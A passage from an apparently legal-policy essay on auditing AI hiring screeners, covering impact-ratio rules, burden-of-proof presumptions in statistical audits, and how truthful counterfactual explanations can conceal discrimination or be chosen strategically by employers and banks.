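The rules also call for historical data on real applicants, whose qualifications differ. Suppose a screener interviews half of the men and half of the women, so the impact ratio is 1. If the women who applied were better qualified, and fair treatment would have given 53% of them interviews, their interview rate is three percentage points too low. A paired test could detect this because it holds qualifications fixed. But the rules allow test data in place of historical data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit.

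Cen and Alur object to the phrase "statistically significant" because a test can produce significant evidence of bias but not of its absence. The outcome therefore depends on whether the auditor presumes that an employer's tool is fair or biased. With 100 men and 100 women and selection rates near 50%, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points isn't significant. With 10,000 of each, a gap of 1.4 points is significant. If the auditor presumes that the tool is fair, the employer does best by supplying little data.

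The law could reverse the presumption and make the employer show, for example, that the gap is below five points. With 100 men and 100 women, the employer couldn't show this even if the observed rates were identical, so it would have a reason to supply more data. Cen and Alur compare the choice of presumption to the burden of proof in court. Neither presumption requires access to the model's weights.

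### A true explanation that hides discrimination

A screener might require five years of experience from men and seven from women. A woman with five years is rejected, and the employer tells her that she would have got an interview with seven. This explanation is true, she could act on it, and it seems to be the kind that the Court of Justice had in mind, since it shows how different data would have changed the result. A man with three years is told, also truthfully, that he needed five. Neither explanation mentions sex, and neither applicant can see the difference in treatment without the other's explanation.

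The woman could ask whether the screener would have accepted the same résumé from a man. But she would have to suspect the problem first, and a changed answer on one résumé might only reflect the model's randomness. Someone has to compare many decisions to show that the screener treats women worse in general. A published impact ratio compares selection rates between groups, so she can't tell from it whether the screener treated her unfairly.

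### Explanations from an interested party

An employer that expects a complaint also has reason to prefer some explanations to others. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, in which the people who give and receive an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones. A developer looking for a fault in its own model wants the most informative explanation, while a bank that has refused a loan wants one that the customer can't use against it.

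The bank can choose which explanation to give without lying, because many explanations can be true of the same decision. Bordt and colleagues looked for changes that would reverse a model's decision in a standard dataset of German loan applications, and found more than 100 for each applicant. The bank can mention the applicant's income and leave out the postcode. It can also choose between models that perform equally well but produce different explanations. On a dataset about diabetes, two models made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP scores could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. Researchers have also shown that providers can deliberately manipulate explanations.

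More access doesn't remove this ambiguity. An examiner with the source code and training data could check that the company ran the explanation program properly, but no fact about the model determines which of several reasonable explanations is correct. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that an outsider with less access may also have far too few pooled decisions and explanations to verify the explanations at all.

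Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly. Their experiments used tables of personal data rather than text, but the argument doesn't depend on the type of input. Yadav and colleagues found that explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs, but this was for simple models and truthful explanations. Bordt and colleagues' conclusion doesn't extend to attributions that auditors compute themselves, because the auditor chooses the method and can test the results.

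The most useful explanation for a rejected applicant is one they can check themselves. If the employer says the screener found no degree, but the résumé lists one, the applicant can prove the error without access to the model. A statement that two more years of experience would have been enough is harder to check, because the applicant would have to submit an altered résumé to the same system, which Article 86 gives them no right to do.
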